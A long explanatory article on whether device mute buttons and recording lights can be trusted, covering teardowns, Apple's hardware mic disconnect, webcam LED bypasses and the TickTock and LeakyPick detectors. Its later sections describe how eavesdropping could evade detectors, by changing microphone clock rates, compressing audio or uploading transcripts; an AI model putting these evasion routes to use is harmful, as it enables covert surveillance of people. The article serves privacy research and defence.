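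When someone presses a button, its metal contacts bounce, and the voltage can jump up and down several times within a few thousandths of a second. A Schmitt trigger's output changes only when the input rises above an upper threshold, and changes back only when it falls below a lower one, so fluctuations between the two have no effect. If the signal is smoothed a little first, the trigger turns one press into one clean pulse.

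A flip-flop stores a single bit, 0 or 1. The type in the Flex has a data input, a clock input and two outputs, Q and its opposite, "not Q". When a pulse arrives at the clock input, the flip-flop copies the value at its data input to Q and holds it there until the next pulse. To make a button that alternates between on and off, engineers usually connect "not Q" back to the data input. Each press then reverses the stored bit:

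Q after the press = not Q before the press

If 1 means muted, pressing the button changes 0 to 1, and pressing it again changes 1 back to 0. No program takes part.

A NAND gate takes two input signals and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Designers use such gates to make one signal depend on another, for example so that a part receives power only under a certain combination of conditions.

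Wearable Reviews' *Is the Amazon Echo Flex mute button real or fake?* (2021) reproduces Electronupdate's account, in which the signal runs from the mute button to a chip marked "ICFJ", next to a flip-flop and a microphone. Electronupdate concluded that the button "appears to be very real and functional" and that the microphones have no power when the button glows red.

This conclusion is tentative because identifying the chips does not show everything connected to them. Flip-flops of this family also have inputs that set or clear the stored bit immediately, without a button press. If the processor is connected to one of those inputs, or to one side of the NAND gate, software might be able to unmute the speaker. To rule this out, an engineer has to trace every connection into the circuit.

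Hackaday's *Taking A Peek Inside Amazon's Latest Dot* (2019) reported that Brian Dorey had found a flip-flop in the third-generation Echo Dot that appeared to cut the sound. One reader asked what would stop someone from turning the microphone back on remotely, and another pointed out that Dorey had not traced the wiring. The repair site iFixit also lists a flip-flop and a Schmitt trigger among the parts of an Echo Dot. Amazon seems to have used similar circuits in several products, but the parts list doesn't show what those circuits connect.

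According to Amazon's *Reset Your Echo Flex*, holding down the microphone button for 20 seconds restores the factory settings, so the Flex's processor must receive some signal when a person presses the button. This does not weaken the mute if the signal travels only from the button to the processor.

The red light is less reliable evidence than the circuit. In *Amazon Echo Flex Teardown*, Dorey examined another Flex and found that a driver chip powers its two two-color lights and takes commands over a data connection, so software probably sets the color. Electronupdate's observation can still be correct, because Amazon's normal software would turn the light red whenever the circuit cuts the power. But altered software might also show red when the circuit hasn't cut the power.

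A more direct test would check the microphones' signal instead of the light. Dorey also found a point on the board that carries this signal after a converter digitizes it. An engineer could record the data there while someone speaks to a muted Flex. Any trace of the voice would show that the mute had failed. Hackaday readers wondered whether a microphone without power might still produce a faint signal, and the same test would check for that.

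### After a power cut

A flip-flop loses its stored bit when the power fails, so a muted speaker could restart with its microphones on. Whether it does depends on how the maker wired the flip-flop's set and clear inputs, and on whether software later applies a saved setting.

The only evidence for the Flex is indirect. A Hackaday reader suggested moving a connection from one of the flip-flop's outputs to the other so that the speaker would start muted. This implies that the speaker normally starts unmuted, but the reader did not report testing a Flex.

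Accounts conflict on whether other Echo models stay muted after losing power. How-To Geek's *How to Stop Your Amazon Echo From Listening In* found that an Echo came back on muted after a power cut. Bild, in *Listen Up (+Down)*, writes that an Echo Dot restarts unmuted after a brief interruption that its owner may not notice. The two articles describe different models, so both could be right.

In How-To Geek's test, the Echo went through its startup sequence, greeted the user and only then returned to mute, so software probably restored the setting. If so, Barnes's claim about the hardwired button can be true only if software on that model could turn the mute on but not off. Engineers can build such a circuit, but someone would have to check whether Amazon did and whether the microphones had power during startup.

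Owners can test in a minute whether a speaker stays muted after losing power by muting it, unplugging it, plugging it back in and saying the wake word once it has started. If the speaker replies, it did not stay muted. If it stays silent and shows its mute light, it has probably kept the setting, unless someone has hacked it.

### How makers describe their own switches

Apple gives the most detail in *Hardware microphone disconnect*, which covers all Mac laptops with Apple processors or the T2 security chip. The disconnect uses hardware alone on every model with an Apple processor, every T2 model from 2019 or later, and all 13-inch MacBook Pros and MacBook Airs with a T2.

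One or more sensors detect that the lid has closed, for example from a magnetic field or the hinge's angle. They send a signal directly to a logic circuit that nobody can reprogram. The circuit filters out brief changes and can wait up to half a second before it disables the microphone. Depending on the model, it blocks either the lines that carry sound data to the processor or an input the microphone needs, such as its clock signal. A digital microphone sends its data in time with the clock, so without a clock it sends nothing.

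Apple designed the disconnect to resist software with complete control of the operating system, and even altered firmware on the T2 chip. Some lid sensors need calibration, and software that could change the calibration might make a closed lid register as open, so Apple permanently locks the sensitive settings during production.

This protection applies only while the lid is closed. When a MacBook is open, its user still depends on software to keep the microphone off. The laptops' cameras have no such circuit because the closed lid covers them. iPads from 2020 onward have a similar microphone disconnect, but it works only when a case that meets Apple's accessory standard is closed. All of this is Apple's own account, but it includes a circuit diagram and specific claims that a laboratory could test.

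Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition, a voice assistant device for people who run their own home automation, has a mute switch that "physically cuts power to the microphone", according to Nabu Casa's *Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition Datasheet*. The device also has a software mute. Home Assistant's *Muting the device* states that nobody can unmute the device from the software while the physical switch is set to mute. A remote attacker could therefore reverse the software mute but not the switch.

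Outsiders can check this design more easily than Amazon's. Nabu Casa's support pages for the *Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition* provide the circuit diagram and board design files, and the company publishes the firmware's source code. The case is screwed together, so an owner can open it without breaking clips. The diagram shows what the maker intended to build, and an owner with a multimeter can check whether the device matches it.

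Amazon and Google write mainly for people who want to know which button to press. Amazon's *Turn Your Echo Device's Microphones On or Off* says that the button disconnects the microphones but doesn't explain how. Electronupdate's teardown supports that claim for the Echo Flex.

Google gives a weaker description of the microphone switch on its Nest Wifi point, a Wi-Fi extender with a built-in assistant. *Turn off the voice assistant on Nest Wifi point* says that the switch, beside the power cord, prevents the device from "listening or responding", but again doesn't say whether it physically disconnects the microphone. Owners can also turn off the orange light that shows the microphone is off. The switch still shows orange, but it is on the back, where a visitor is unlikely to look.

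Sonos has moved toward stronger designs with its Era 100 speaker, which has a switch on the back for all the microphones. The switch disconnects all power to the microphone hardware, according to iFixit. Voice services have a separate control on top, so an owner can use that for convenience and the switch when the microphones need to be off. Sonos also sells a version without microphones, the Era 100 SL, according to SoundGuys' *Sonos launches new Play portable speaker, introduces mic-free Era 100 SL*.

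### What a working mute leaves open

Electronupdate and Dorey each opened one Echo Flex. Their findings apply to other units only if Amazon used the same board, and a later production run could have different wiring behind the same button. Makers change boards without telling customers. Hackaday noted that the third-generation Echo Dot contained undocumented changes, including the removal of a USB port that hackers had used on earlier versions. Owners also cannot repeat Electronupdate's whole examination on a speaker they want to keep using, because removing a chip's casing usually destroys the chip.

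A smart speaker's mute button does not control the microphones on other devices that can reach the same assistant. Amazon says that a muted Echo still responds to voice commands made through the Alexa app or an Alexa voice remote, which use the phone's or remote's own microphone. How-To Geek presents this as a convenience, because the remote's microphone works only while someone presses its button. Whether a phone is listening is harder to assess, because it depends on the phone's software and permissions. Someone who wants a private conversation has to consider every microphone in the room, including those that visitors bring.

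Other parts can also respond to sound. A loudspeaker contains a coil in a magnetic field, and sound waves that move the coil produce a small voltage. Readers of Hackaday remarked that most loudspeakers make decent microphones and that ceramic capacitors, which are common on circuit boards, make mediocre ones, but they gave no measurements. An eavesdropper would also need a route from the part to something that can record the signal. In the Flex, Dorey found the microphones connected to an input converter and the loudspeaker to a separate output converter with its own amplifier. The teardown shows no route from the loudspeaker to the input converter, so eavesdropping through the loudspeaker by software alone is unlikely on this model. A device in which one chip handles sound in both directions would need to be examined separately.

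Phones and watches contain motion sensors, which can pick up vibrations from speech. A digital recording can represent frequencies only up to half its sampling rate, so a microphone sampled 16,000 times a second captures sound up to 8,000 hertz. A motion sensor read 200 times a second captures vibrations only up to 100 hertz, roughly the pitch of a deep male voice. It misses most of what distinguishes one word from another, though higher frequencies may leave distorted traces. A signal too crude to carry words can still reveal what people are doing at home. In the Webex experiment, three numbers a minute were enough to tell a barking dog from a vacuum cleaner.

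Some owners have modified their devices to cut off the microphones. According to Bild, the hobbyist Andrew Peters put a tiny separate computer inside an Echo Dot. When he presses both volume buttons, it holds down the single data line that all seven microphones share, so no sound reaches the processor. A program still operates this mute, but it runs on a chip that Amazon's software does not control. Southern Fried Science's *Alexa, open the pod bay doors* describes two attempts to stop an Echo from listening. The first, a device that masked sound with white noise, was slow and unreliable. The second, removing the microphones altogether, worked best.

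## Can an indicator light be trusted?

Most people judge what a device's mute button does by looking at a light rather than opening the device. The light is good evidence only if the circuit prevents the microphone or camera from running without it. Makers control these lights in three ways, which owners can't tell apart from the outside.

### Three ways to drive a light

In the simplest design, a program turns on the sensor and the light in separate steps, so a bug, a company decision or an attacker can leave the light off while the sensor runs. Some webcams, such as Logitech's QuickCam Pro 9000, came with a control for disabling the light. *iSeeYou* (Brocker and Checkoway, 2014) called this a very bad idea because it gives malware the same ability.

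In another design, the camera's firmware sets an electrical signal that controls the light. A webcam usually contains an image sensor and a microcontroller, a small processor that passes the pictures to the computer. Designers can connect the light to the wire the microcontroller uses to start and stop the sensor, so one signal controls both. This works only as long as the sensor responds to the signal.

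The strongest design puts the light on the sensor's power supply. According to Brocker and Checkoway, image sensors tend to have a separate power connection for the part that detects light, so a single switch can feed both that part and the indicator. Firmware still decides when to close the switch, but it can't power the sensor and leave the indicator dark:

capture → the sensor has power → the light has power → the light is on

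Concluding that a camera is off because its light is dark assumes that the sensor can't have power unless the light does. In the other two designs, it can. Sonos describes the microphones in its One speaker as sharing power with their light, which fits the shared-power design.

Even when a light shares power with its sensor, the sensor can run without the user seeing a light if the light has burned out or is covered with tape. The light also shows only whether its own sensor is on, and Brocker and Checkoway noted that laptop microphones generally had no indicator.

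A working light can also flash too briefly for users to understand why it came on. In 2008 the Lower Merion School District in Pennsylvania gave its students MacBooks with software that let officials take pictures through the webcam. Over the next 18 months, officials took more than 30,000. The green light flashed briefly each time, as Apple intended, and those flashes were the first sign of what was happening. Some teachers were worried enough to cover their own cameras.

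### The MacBook and ThinkPad webcams

Brocker and Checkoway studied the first generation of Apple's built-in iSight cameras, found in MacBooks and iMacs until about 2008. Apple's designers had clearly tried to make the light reliable by connecting it to the sensor's standby signal. When the microcontroller put the sensor on standby, the sensor stopped sending pictures and the light went out; ending standby started the sensor and turned the light on. Firmware could not use this signal to run the sensor with the light off.

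The weakness was a setting that made the camera's sensor ignore the standby signal. A program without administrator rights could reprogram the camera's firmware to use that setting, after which the signal controlled only the light. The light's wiring stayed intact, but the light no longer showed whether the camera was recording.

Even people with a strong motive to find the flaw had trusted the light. On internet forums, people who used malware to spy through webcams had been asking how to turn off the light, and others had answered that it was impossible because the light was part of the hardware.

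Brocker and Checkoway reported the problem to Apple in July 2013. Apple employees followed up several times but did not mention any planned fix. The researchers released a program that blocked anyone without administrator rights from reprogramming the camera, but they considered a hardware change the proper solution. They also recommended that makers store the firmware on the camera and have it accept only updates with a valid cryptographic signature. They made no claim about Apple's later cameras.

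Ten years later, in a Seoul talk titled *Lights Out*, Konovalov (2024) described a similar attack on the Lenovo ThinkPad X230, whose design was weaker than the MacBook's. OSTechNix explains that the light connects to a pin on the camera's controller, and firmware can set that pin. Malware could therefore turn off the light without anyone touching the laptop. According to Thinkst's abstract of the talk (2024), the camera kept recording, and a few classic ThinkPads use the same webcam module.

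These cases involve old laptops, so they cannot show how many current webcams have the same flaw. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) reports that most webcam lights share a connection with the camera but that software controls some of them.

### Indicators on the screen

Many newer devices show a colored dot on the screen instead of a separate light. On phones with Android 12 or later, an icon appears when an app uses the microphone or camera, as *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) describes. On-screen indicators extend coverage to microphones, but software draws them, so an attacker who controls the operating system might be able to draw over them.

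Apple's MacBook Neo addresses this risk. Apple's *Mac on-screen camera indicator light* states that the design should prevent untrusted software from using the camera without showing the indicator, even if that software controls the kernel, the core of the operating system. The two-sentence note does not explain how.

In Daring Fireball's *Apple Exclaves and the Secure Design of the MacBook Neo’s On-Screen Camera* (2026), the developer Guilherme Rambo explains how the on-screen indicator works. Its code runs in an exclave, an isolated area of the chip with its own small operating system, and draws the dot directly through the display hardware, bypassing the kernel. Rambo considers this "almost as secure as the hardware indicator light", and it covers the microphone too. iMore's *This secret M4 iPad security feature* reports that Rambo first found the mechanism in the M4 iPad Pro.

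If the design works as described, it protects against a remote attacker who controls macOS, but not against Apple, which writes the exclave's software. It is also harder for outsiders to check than a wired light. An engineer with a meter can confirm that a light shares a camera's power line, but checking an exclave means examining the chip's software. Users will also miss the dot if the screen is off or they are looking elsewhere.

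### What the light on Meta's glasses covers

The light on smart glasses faces other people, whereas a laptop's light faces its owner. Meta's glasses have a white light on the front called the capture LED. According to Meta (2026), it blinks briefly for a photo and continuously during a video, and it has no off switch.

The light means that the wearer is streaming or taking a photo or video for their own gallery. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) explains that the light stays off when AI features use the camera, for example to translate a menu. In that case, the glasses send a photo to Meta's servers, according to a Meta help page.

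Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* says that the company does not save these images to the gallery and automatically blurs faces and license plates in them. But the help page says that the wearer can review them later in the Meta AI app, so they are still stored somewhere. Bystanders who see that the indicator light is off may still be in a photo on a company's server, with their faces blurred if the software worked.

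Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI request. That concern is reasonable, but if the light stays off during these requests, people can no longer assume that the camera is off when the light is dark. A blinking light still shows that someone is taking a photo or video.

The light on the first Ray-Ban Meta glasses, from 2023, still comes on whenever the camera is used. Meta attributes this to "the device architecture" without describing the circuit. The exception suggests that the camera itself triggers the light on those glasses, whereas on later models software controls which uses turn it on.

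Another feature, autocapture, takes quick images to judge whether a moment is worth recording and then films a clip. Meta's *How to use autocapture on AI glasses* says the light comes on when the glasses record a video.

Even a working, uncovered light does not show whether smart glasses are recording only audio, according to Techwalla's *How to Tell If Someone Is Recording You With Smart Glasses*. In October 2026, some Ray-Ban Meta owners found unprompted recordings. The light they had seen was a notification light inside the frame, visible only to the wearer.

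Future glasses may use the light even less. *Meta Just Locked Down the Privacy Light* (Reeves, 2026) summarizes a July 2026 Financial Times report that Meta was testing prototype glasses that photograph the wearer's surroundings every few seconds. In the report, people familiar with the project said Meta had no plan to turn on the light. Meta may never sell the prototype, and it could still decide to use the light.

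### A light that must hold against the owner

The light on a laptop protects its owner from a remote attacker, but the light on camera glasses has to protect strangers from the owner, who has the device in hand and can take as long as necessary to alter it. Having the light share power with the camera is not enough, because the camera can keep working after the owner covers or destroys the light.

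Beginning with the second generation, Meta's glasses therefore disable the camera if they detect that something is blocking the light. Some owners responded by modifying the hardware. In October 2025, 404 Media's *A $60 Mod to Meta’s Ray-Bans Disables Its Privacy-Protecting Recording Light* described a hobbyist who disabled the light for paying customers. The altered glasses otherwise worked normally and looked new, so a bystander could not recognize them.

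In July 2026 Meta introduced a stronger safeguard that also disables the camera if the glasses detect that someone has tampered with or destroyed the light. Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update* reports that the update is mandatory and covers the company's Ray-Ban, Oakley and own-brand glasses. Meta also removes ads for such modifications from its platforms and threatens the sellers with legal action.

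Another flaw emerged within weeks. The glasses had checked for a blocked light only at the start of a recording, according to Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026). Meta released a fix in August. A year earlier, its *Bystander Privacy* paper had said that the glasses disabled capture if someone covered the light while "actively capturing", so its readers would have assumed more protection than the glasses provided.

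Alex Himel, who runs Meta's wearables business, expects more updates to be necessary. Andrew Bosworth, the company's chief technology officer, called the problem "a cat and mouse game", according to Quartz. Each update makes casual misuse harder, which matters because most people who want to film covertly are not engineers. But the check is software running on hardware the owner controls, and a bystander can't tell whether a stranger's glasses have passed it.

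### Do people notice the light?

Portnoff and colleagues tested whether people notice a webcam light that works properly. They invited 98 people to a university laboratory, telling them the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. Each participant spent 10 to 15 minutes reading, writing an essay, playing a game or watching a talk on a Toshiba laptop with a blue light next to the webcam. They then completed a short test on paper in front of the laptop. During each of the two tasks, the webcam recorded for ten seconds at a random moment.

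| Evidence that the participant noticed | Computer task | Paper task |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned the light or webcam without prompting | 27.6% | 0% |
| Picked the light or the recording from a list | 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Looked at the camera, according to the recording | 48.9% | 4.3% |

The last row covers the 94 people who let the researchers use their recordings. The researchers had no video from before the light came on, so they couldn't rule out that some of these people glanced at the camera by chance. But the figures are close to those from the list, so it is fairly safe to say that about half the participants missed the light while looking at the screen, and nearly everyone missed it while looking at paper.

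The paper task is closer to the situations that worry people most, in which someone is near an open laptop but not using it. The same researchers separately surveyed 492 people and found that 41 percent were comfortable changing clothes in front of an open laptop.

Participants who noticed the webcam light did not always understand it. Of the 44 who noticed it during the computer task, 20 reported only a light and not that the webcam was recording, though some of them may have missed that they could choose more than one answer. In the survey, 19 people said their webcam light had come on when they were not using the camera, and 18 of them thought this was normal or a human error.

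A second experiment, with 81 people, tested a much larger signal, a translucent red camera symbol that flashed across the whole screen and then kept blinking in a corner. During the computer task, 93.2 percent of the people shown the symbol noticed it, while 40.5 percent of those who had only the blue light noticed the light. During the paper task, the figures were 59.1 and 5.4 percent. But people shown the symbol were no more likely to report after the computer task that the webcam had recorded them. Only 25.0 percent did, compared with 37.8 percent of those with only the blue light, a difference that could be due to chance. Some remembered only red arrows or shapes.

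Evidence about glasses is less direct, and the sources here don't measure how often bystanders notice the light. Brian X. Chen of the New York Times took 200 photos and videos in public with Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and nobody looked at the light or confronted him, according to Pixel Envy's *Meta's Ray-Bans Are Alarming for Privacy in Private Spaces, Not in Public*. Chen wasn't surprised, since it's rude to stare at a stranger's glasses. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) studied YouTube videos by people who use such devices. Users said the light was hard to see by day, and one liked how "sneaky" the glasses were because his fiancée didn't notice when he photographed her. University of Sydney research (2026) on 350 Instagram videos also found this kind of filming hard for bystanders to detect.

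In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 525 people in China, 293 as bystanders and 232 as current or potential wearers. The indicator lights were considered sufficient by 41.3 percent of bystanders and 35.3 percent of wearers. Around four in ten in each group said the lights were too small and easy to overlook, and similar shares said people unfamiliar with the lights would not understand them. When asked what they would add, 71.7 percent of bystanders and 58.6 percent of wearers chose a sound. Meta considers a sound impractical because people at a distance would not hear it.

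The survey measured opinions, not whether people can spot a light. All respondents had also just seen photographs showing where the light is and read an explanation of what it means, unlike people on the street. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a review of research on smart glasses, notes that a study based on wearers' experiences also did not directly measure how often bystanders detect recording. Repeating Portnoff's experiment with glasses would provide better evidence of whether people notice the light than another survey would.

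### One color, opposite meanings

Someone who notices a light still has to know what it means, and makers have not agreed on a color code.

| Light | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Red on an Amazon Echo | Microphones muted |
| Blinking red on many video cameras | Recording |
| Orange on a Google Nest Wifi point | Microphone off |
| Orange dot on an iPhone or iPad | Microphone in use |
| Blue on an Amazon Echo | Sending audio |
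| Blue beside the webcam on the Toshiba laptop | Camera recording |
| Blinking white on Meta's glasses | Photo or video for the gallery, or streaming |

A visitor who knows that video cameras show a red light when recording could think the red light on a muted Echo means the same, which is a harmless mistake. But someone who has learned from a Nest device that orange means "off" could see the orange dot on a phone and think its microphone is off when it is on. Meta chose white for its "combination of visibility and experience", but in the YouTube study, many bystanders did not know what the light was for, because it lacked the blinking red they associated with recording.

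The dots on phones confuse people too. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), a study of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, asked participants about the orange microphone dot. Two guessed it was related to Wi-Fi, and another connected it with the availability status in a workplace app such as Teams. One wanted to remove it but decided to leave it after hearing what it was for.

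### Lights for "on" and lights for "off"

A recording light and a mute light fail in opposite ways.

| | Recording light | Mute light |
|---|---|---|
| Lit | The sensor is probably on | The sensor is off, or software is lighting the lamp falsely |
| Dark | The sensor is off, or the light is broken, covered or suppressed | The sensor is probably on, or the light is broken |

A recording light is dark when the camera is off, so if the light breaks, the camera will look off even while it is recording. A mute light is safer if it breaks, because it is lit when the microphone is off. If it burns out, the owner will think a muted speaker is listening, which does no harm. But an attacker who controls the mute light can turn it on while the speaker is listening.

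Recording lights and mute lights also differ in their wiring. A recording light can draw its power from the same line as the sensor. A mute light has to glow when the microphone's line has no power, so it needs its own supply and a circuit that lights it only then. Engineers can build this circuit from simple logic chips, although the Echo Flex's red light probably depends on software. A device with both kinds of light, each on a circuit of this sort, would reveal some faults by itself, because one of the two should always be lit.

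People can block a camera's lens instead of relying on a light. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites an earlier study by Koelle and colleagues in which participants strongly preferred a physical shutter to a light, because they could see that it blocked the lens. Microphones are harder to block because, as Do and colleagues point out, sound can pass through a physical barrier, even a closed door.

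## Can listening be detected from outside the device?

Listening can sometimes be detected from outside the device. A digital microphone gives off faint radio noise while it runs, and an upload appears as traffic on the home network. Anyone who can pick up these unintended signals, which engineers call side channels, can check a device without trusting its light, button or maker. But the signals show only that a microphone is running or that data is leaving the house.

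### The microphone's clock

Many laptop microphones are small chips that convert sound into digital data. The converter takes its timing from a clock signal, a voltage that switches between high and low at a steady rate. These microphones accept clock rates from about 512 kilohertz to 4.8 megahertz (MHz). If the rate drops below 250 kilohertz, the microphone enters sleep mode and records nothing.

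Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues (2022), in *TickTock*, showed that this signal leaks out of most laptops. The clock reaches the microphone through a cable, and some of its energy escapes as radio waves wherever the cable's impedance (its opposition to a rapidly changing current) suddenly changes. Where a connector with impedance Z₁ meets a cable with impedance Z₂, the share of the signal that bounces back is roughly

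(Z₂ − Z₁) / (Z₂ + Z₁)

and the more that bounces back, the more leaks. A sharp bend in the cable has a similar effect. The clock can also spread through electrical ground connections that the microphone shares with other parts. On one Dell laptop, the researchers picked it up near the Wi-Fi antenna.

The researchers placed a small probe against the laptop's case and connected it to an amplifier, a $140 radio receiver and a cheap single-board computer (a Raspberry Pi). The prototype takes up part of a table, but they hope to shrink it to the size of a USB stick.

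On a Dell Latitude E5570, the microphone's clock ran at 2.048 MHz. Because the clock signal switches abruptly between two levels, it also contains energy at multiples of that frequency, mostly the odd ones (6.144, 10.240, 14.336 MHz and so on). The probe picked up this series of peaks while the laptop was recording and lost it when recording stopped. Screens, chargers and other parts also give off radio noise, so a single peak could come from any of them, but several peaks at the right spacing probably come from one clock. TickTock's software looked for at least three peaks. It could also work out the basic frequency from the multiples, which was often necessary because the lowest peak was missing from more than 60 percent of the readings.

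Each laptop model needs its own setup. Someone scans the case once with the microphone on and once with it off, looking for a frequency that appears only when it is on. A third scan finds the spot where that frequency is strongest, which may cover only a few square centimeters. Owners of the same model can reuse the frequency and the spot.

The researchers found the microphone's clock signal in 27 of 30 laptops. They took 650 readings from each of those 27 laptops while it was recording and 650 while it was not. TickTock detected the microphone in 17,480 of the 17,550 readings made during recording, or 99.6 percent, and raised no false alarms in the other 17,550.

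All three failures were MacBooks. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that the aluminum case and short internal cables keep the signal from leaking out. On a 2017 model they found a weak clock signal, but only with some recording apps. With more sensitive equipment, they found a possible clock signal on four of ten further models. Good shielding therefore makes it harder for an outsider to check a microphone, even though its purpose isn't to hide recording.

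### False alarms and ways around the detector

TickTock raised no false alarms in tests on laptops that were not playing sound. On 20 of the 27 laptops, playing sound started the clock signal that TickTock detects, probably because the loudspeaker and microphone share it. With sound playing and the microphone off, TickTock was correct in only 26.2 percent of readings on average. For the six laptops released in 2019 or later, the figure was 83.4 percent. On two laptops running an older version of Linux, the clock never stopped, so TickTock nearly always reported that the microphone was on.

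An owner who gets an alarm with every song will learn to ignore the alarms. A spy program could exploit this by recording only while the laptop plays music, although the recording would also contain the music.

Ramesh and colleagues designed TickTock to work against a remote attacker who controls all of a laptop's software, including its audio drivers. Such an attacker still can't run a digital microphone without a clock. But the detector looks for only one clock frequency per laptop model, with a tolerance of 10 kilohertz. To reduce false alarms, it also reports "off" if it finds other clock frequencies at the same time. An attacker might therefore escape detection by running the microphone at another frequency it accepts, if the laptop's audio chip allows this. A detector that searched the whole range would be harder to evade but would probably raise more false alarms.

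TickTock cannot detect analog microphones, which don't need a clock, or a separate recorder hidden inside the laptop. Software can also pick up sound without using a microphone. In *Your Camera Can Hear You*, Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) picked up speech playing through a phone's own loudspeaker from the motion data that its camera uses to steady the picture.

### Phones and smart speakers

TickTock worked less well on other devices. The researchers tested 40 and found a usable clock in 21.

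| Type of device | Usable clock found | Average detection rate on those devices |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 27 of 30 | 99.6% |
| Phones | 10 of 17 | 76.9% |
| Tablets | 5 of 7 | 91.0% |
| USB webcams | 4 of 8 | 99.8% |
| Smart speakers | 2 of 8 | 94% |

Phones have shorter internal cables, which leak less, and some contain analog microphones. The four webcams that failed all had analog microphones.

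TickTock can't reveal a false activation. A smart speaker waiting for its wake word has to keep its microphone running, so the microphone's clock should run all day. The probe would pick up the same signal whether the speaker was discarding the sound, recording by mistake or streaming to a server. Ramesh and colleagues count all of these as recording, because in each case the microphone is turning sound into data.

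It can help test a mute button, though. The researchers checked each speaker while it was waiting for its wake word and again after they muted it. On the Facebook Portal Mini and the second-generation Google Nest Hub, the microphone clock stopped when they pressed mute. That is good evidence that the microphones had stopped producing data, and it doesn't depend on the mute light. On the Google Home Mini, Apple's HomePod Mini, the Lenovo Smart Clock and the Mi Smart Clock, a signal resembling a microphone clock continued after muting. The researchers found no clock on the Echo Show 5 or the Google Nest Mini, so they couldn't test muting on those two.

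Ramesh and colleagues concluded that the four speakers whose clocks kept running probably had software mutes. They may be right, but a circuit can also mute a microphone by blocking its data line while the clock keeps running, as Apple's does on some MacBooks. A running clock is therefore a reason to open the speaker and trace its wiring, which is the only way to tell which kind of mute it has.

### What a router shows

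Encryption hides the contents of a smart speaker's data, but someone monitoring the router can still see which device sent each packet of data, when, to which address and how large it was.

Uncompressed speech stands out in network traffic because it uses a lot of data. Amazon's voice service accepts audio of 16,000 samples a second at 16 bits each, or 256 kilobits a second, so a ten-second request takes up 320 kilobytes. According to *LeakyPick* (Mitev, Pazii and colleagues, 2020), an idle Alexa device sends far less, with a small burst every 20 seconds, a medium one every five minutes and a large one every ten hours.

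One detector, built from a Raspberry Pi and a small loudspeaker for less than $40, plays words or noises into a room and monitors which devices' network traffic changes in response. Because the detector controls when each sound plays, it can distinguish a reaction from a burst of traffic that would have happened anyway.

LeakyPick has two ways to recognize an upload. The simpler one measures a device's outgoing data each second and raises an alarm if the rate stays above 23 kilobits a second for five seconds. It caught 96 percent of audio uploads, with a false positive rate of 4 percent. The test covered an Echo Dot, a Google Home, a HomePod and a home security hub that reacts to barking dogs and breaking glass.

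The other method compares traffic from a quiet period with traffic after a sound. LeakyPick sorts the packets by size and uses a t-test, a standard statistical test, to estimate how likely a difference this large would be if the device had not reacted. Scientists usually require a probability below 5 percent to claim a difference. Mitev and colleagues set the limit at 42 to 43 percent because it worked best on their data, so they used the test more as an adjustable detector than as proof. At this setting, LeakyPick caught 94 percent of uploads with a false positive rate of 6 percent. The paper's abstract gives the 94 percent figure for eight devices, but it was measured on only the same four. In three homes where people used smart speakers normally, the rates were 93 and 7 percent.

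LeakyPick compared traffic in half-minute steps, or 2,880 a day, so a false positive rate of 7 percent would produce about 200 false alarms a day for a speaker that sent no audio. For this reason, LeakyPick has to repeat a probe several times before it can flag a device. A speaker that responds to a sound will usually respond again, while a burst of background traffic is unlikely to coincide with the sound every time.

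LeakyPick works without prior information about a device, so it can be used to find microphones that owners don't know they have. Mitev and colleagues cite Google's Nest security system, which had a microphone that neither its packaging nor its documentation mentioned. They also tried classifiers trained on examples, but when one trained on Alexa traffic was applied to Siri traffic, only about 35 percent of its detections were correct. In principle, even a guest could use LeakyPick, because someone within range of a Wi-Fi network can see its packet sizes without joining it.

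Similar systems find hidden cameras. Compressed video takes more data when the picture changes, so a person can walk around or switch the lights on and off and see whether a device's traffic changes too. Mitev and colleagues cite one system that uses movement and another that uses lighting.

LeakyPick assumes that a device sends audio as soon as it hears something, so it would miss a device that stored recordings and uploaded them at night. It would also miss a device if none of the test sounds triggered it. The Nest Protect smoke alarm, for example, did not react to any of the words the researchers played.

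### How an hour of speech can shrink

A device can also avoid a large upload by making the data smaller. Speech compressed to 16 kilobits a second is still easy to understand, and an hour of it comes to

16,000 bits × 3,600 seconds ÷ 8 = 7.2 million bytes, or 7.2 megabytes

An audio stream of 16 kilobits a second is below LeakyPick's alarm threshold of 23 kilobits a second. Mitev and colleagues acknowledge that a purpose-built bug could compress audio heavily, but argue that the audio might then be too poor for automatic speech recognition and that their statistical test would detect the change anyway. The argument about quality is weak at 16 kilobits a second. The statistical test could still detect an immediate upload, but not one that the device delays or spreads over the day.

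A transcript is far smaller. At 150 words a minute, an hour of continuous talk contains 9,000 words. Allowing six bytes for each, five letters and a space, gives

9,000 × 6 = 54,000 bytes, or 54 kilobytes

The audio is more than 130 times as large as the transcript. Spread over an hour, the transcript adds only 120 bits a second to the device's traffic. The device could also send the whole transcript in one second without triggering LeakyPick's simpler alarm, which requires five busy seconds in a row. The transcript would look much like a status report or a check for updates to someone monitoring the router's traffic.

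To produce a transcript, the device has to recognize speech without help from a server. Phones could do this years ago. Pan, Ren and colleagues (2018) found in *Panoptispy* that two voice assistants, Hound and Robin, transcribed requests on the phone and uploaded only the text. A small speaker has less computing power, but it could listen for a short list of words and send a message even smaller than a transcript.

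Transcription does not hide the microphone's clock, so TickTock's probe could still reveal that a phone's microphone is on when the phone should not be listening, provided the probe can detect that phone's clock. A speaker waiting for its wake word is the hardest case, because its clock is supposed to run and its maker or an attacker could disguise a transcript as routine traffic.

### Do phones eavesdrop for advertising?

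Many people suspect that their phones listen to their conversations, because they have seen an advertisement for something they had only talked about. In the largest test described here, Pan and colleagues collected 17,260 Android apps from four app stores and found that 43.8 percent requested permission to use the microphone. They then ran 9,100 of the apps on ten real phones while a program tapped the screen at random. They decrypted the traffic and searched it for audio, image and video files.

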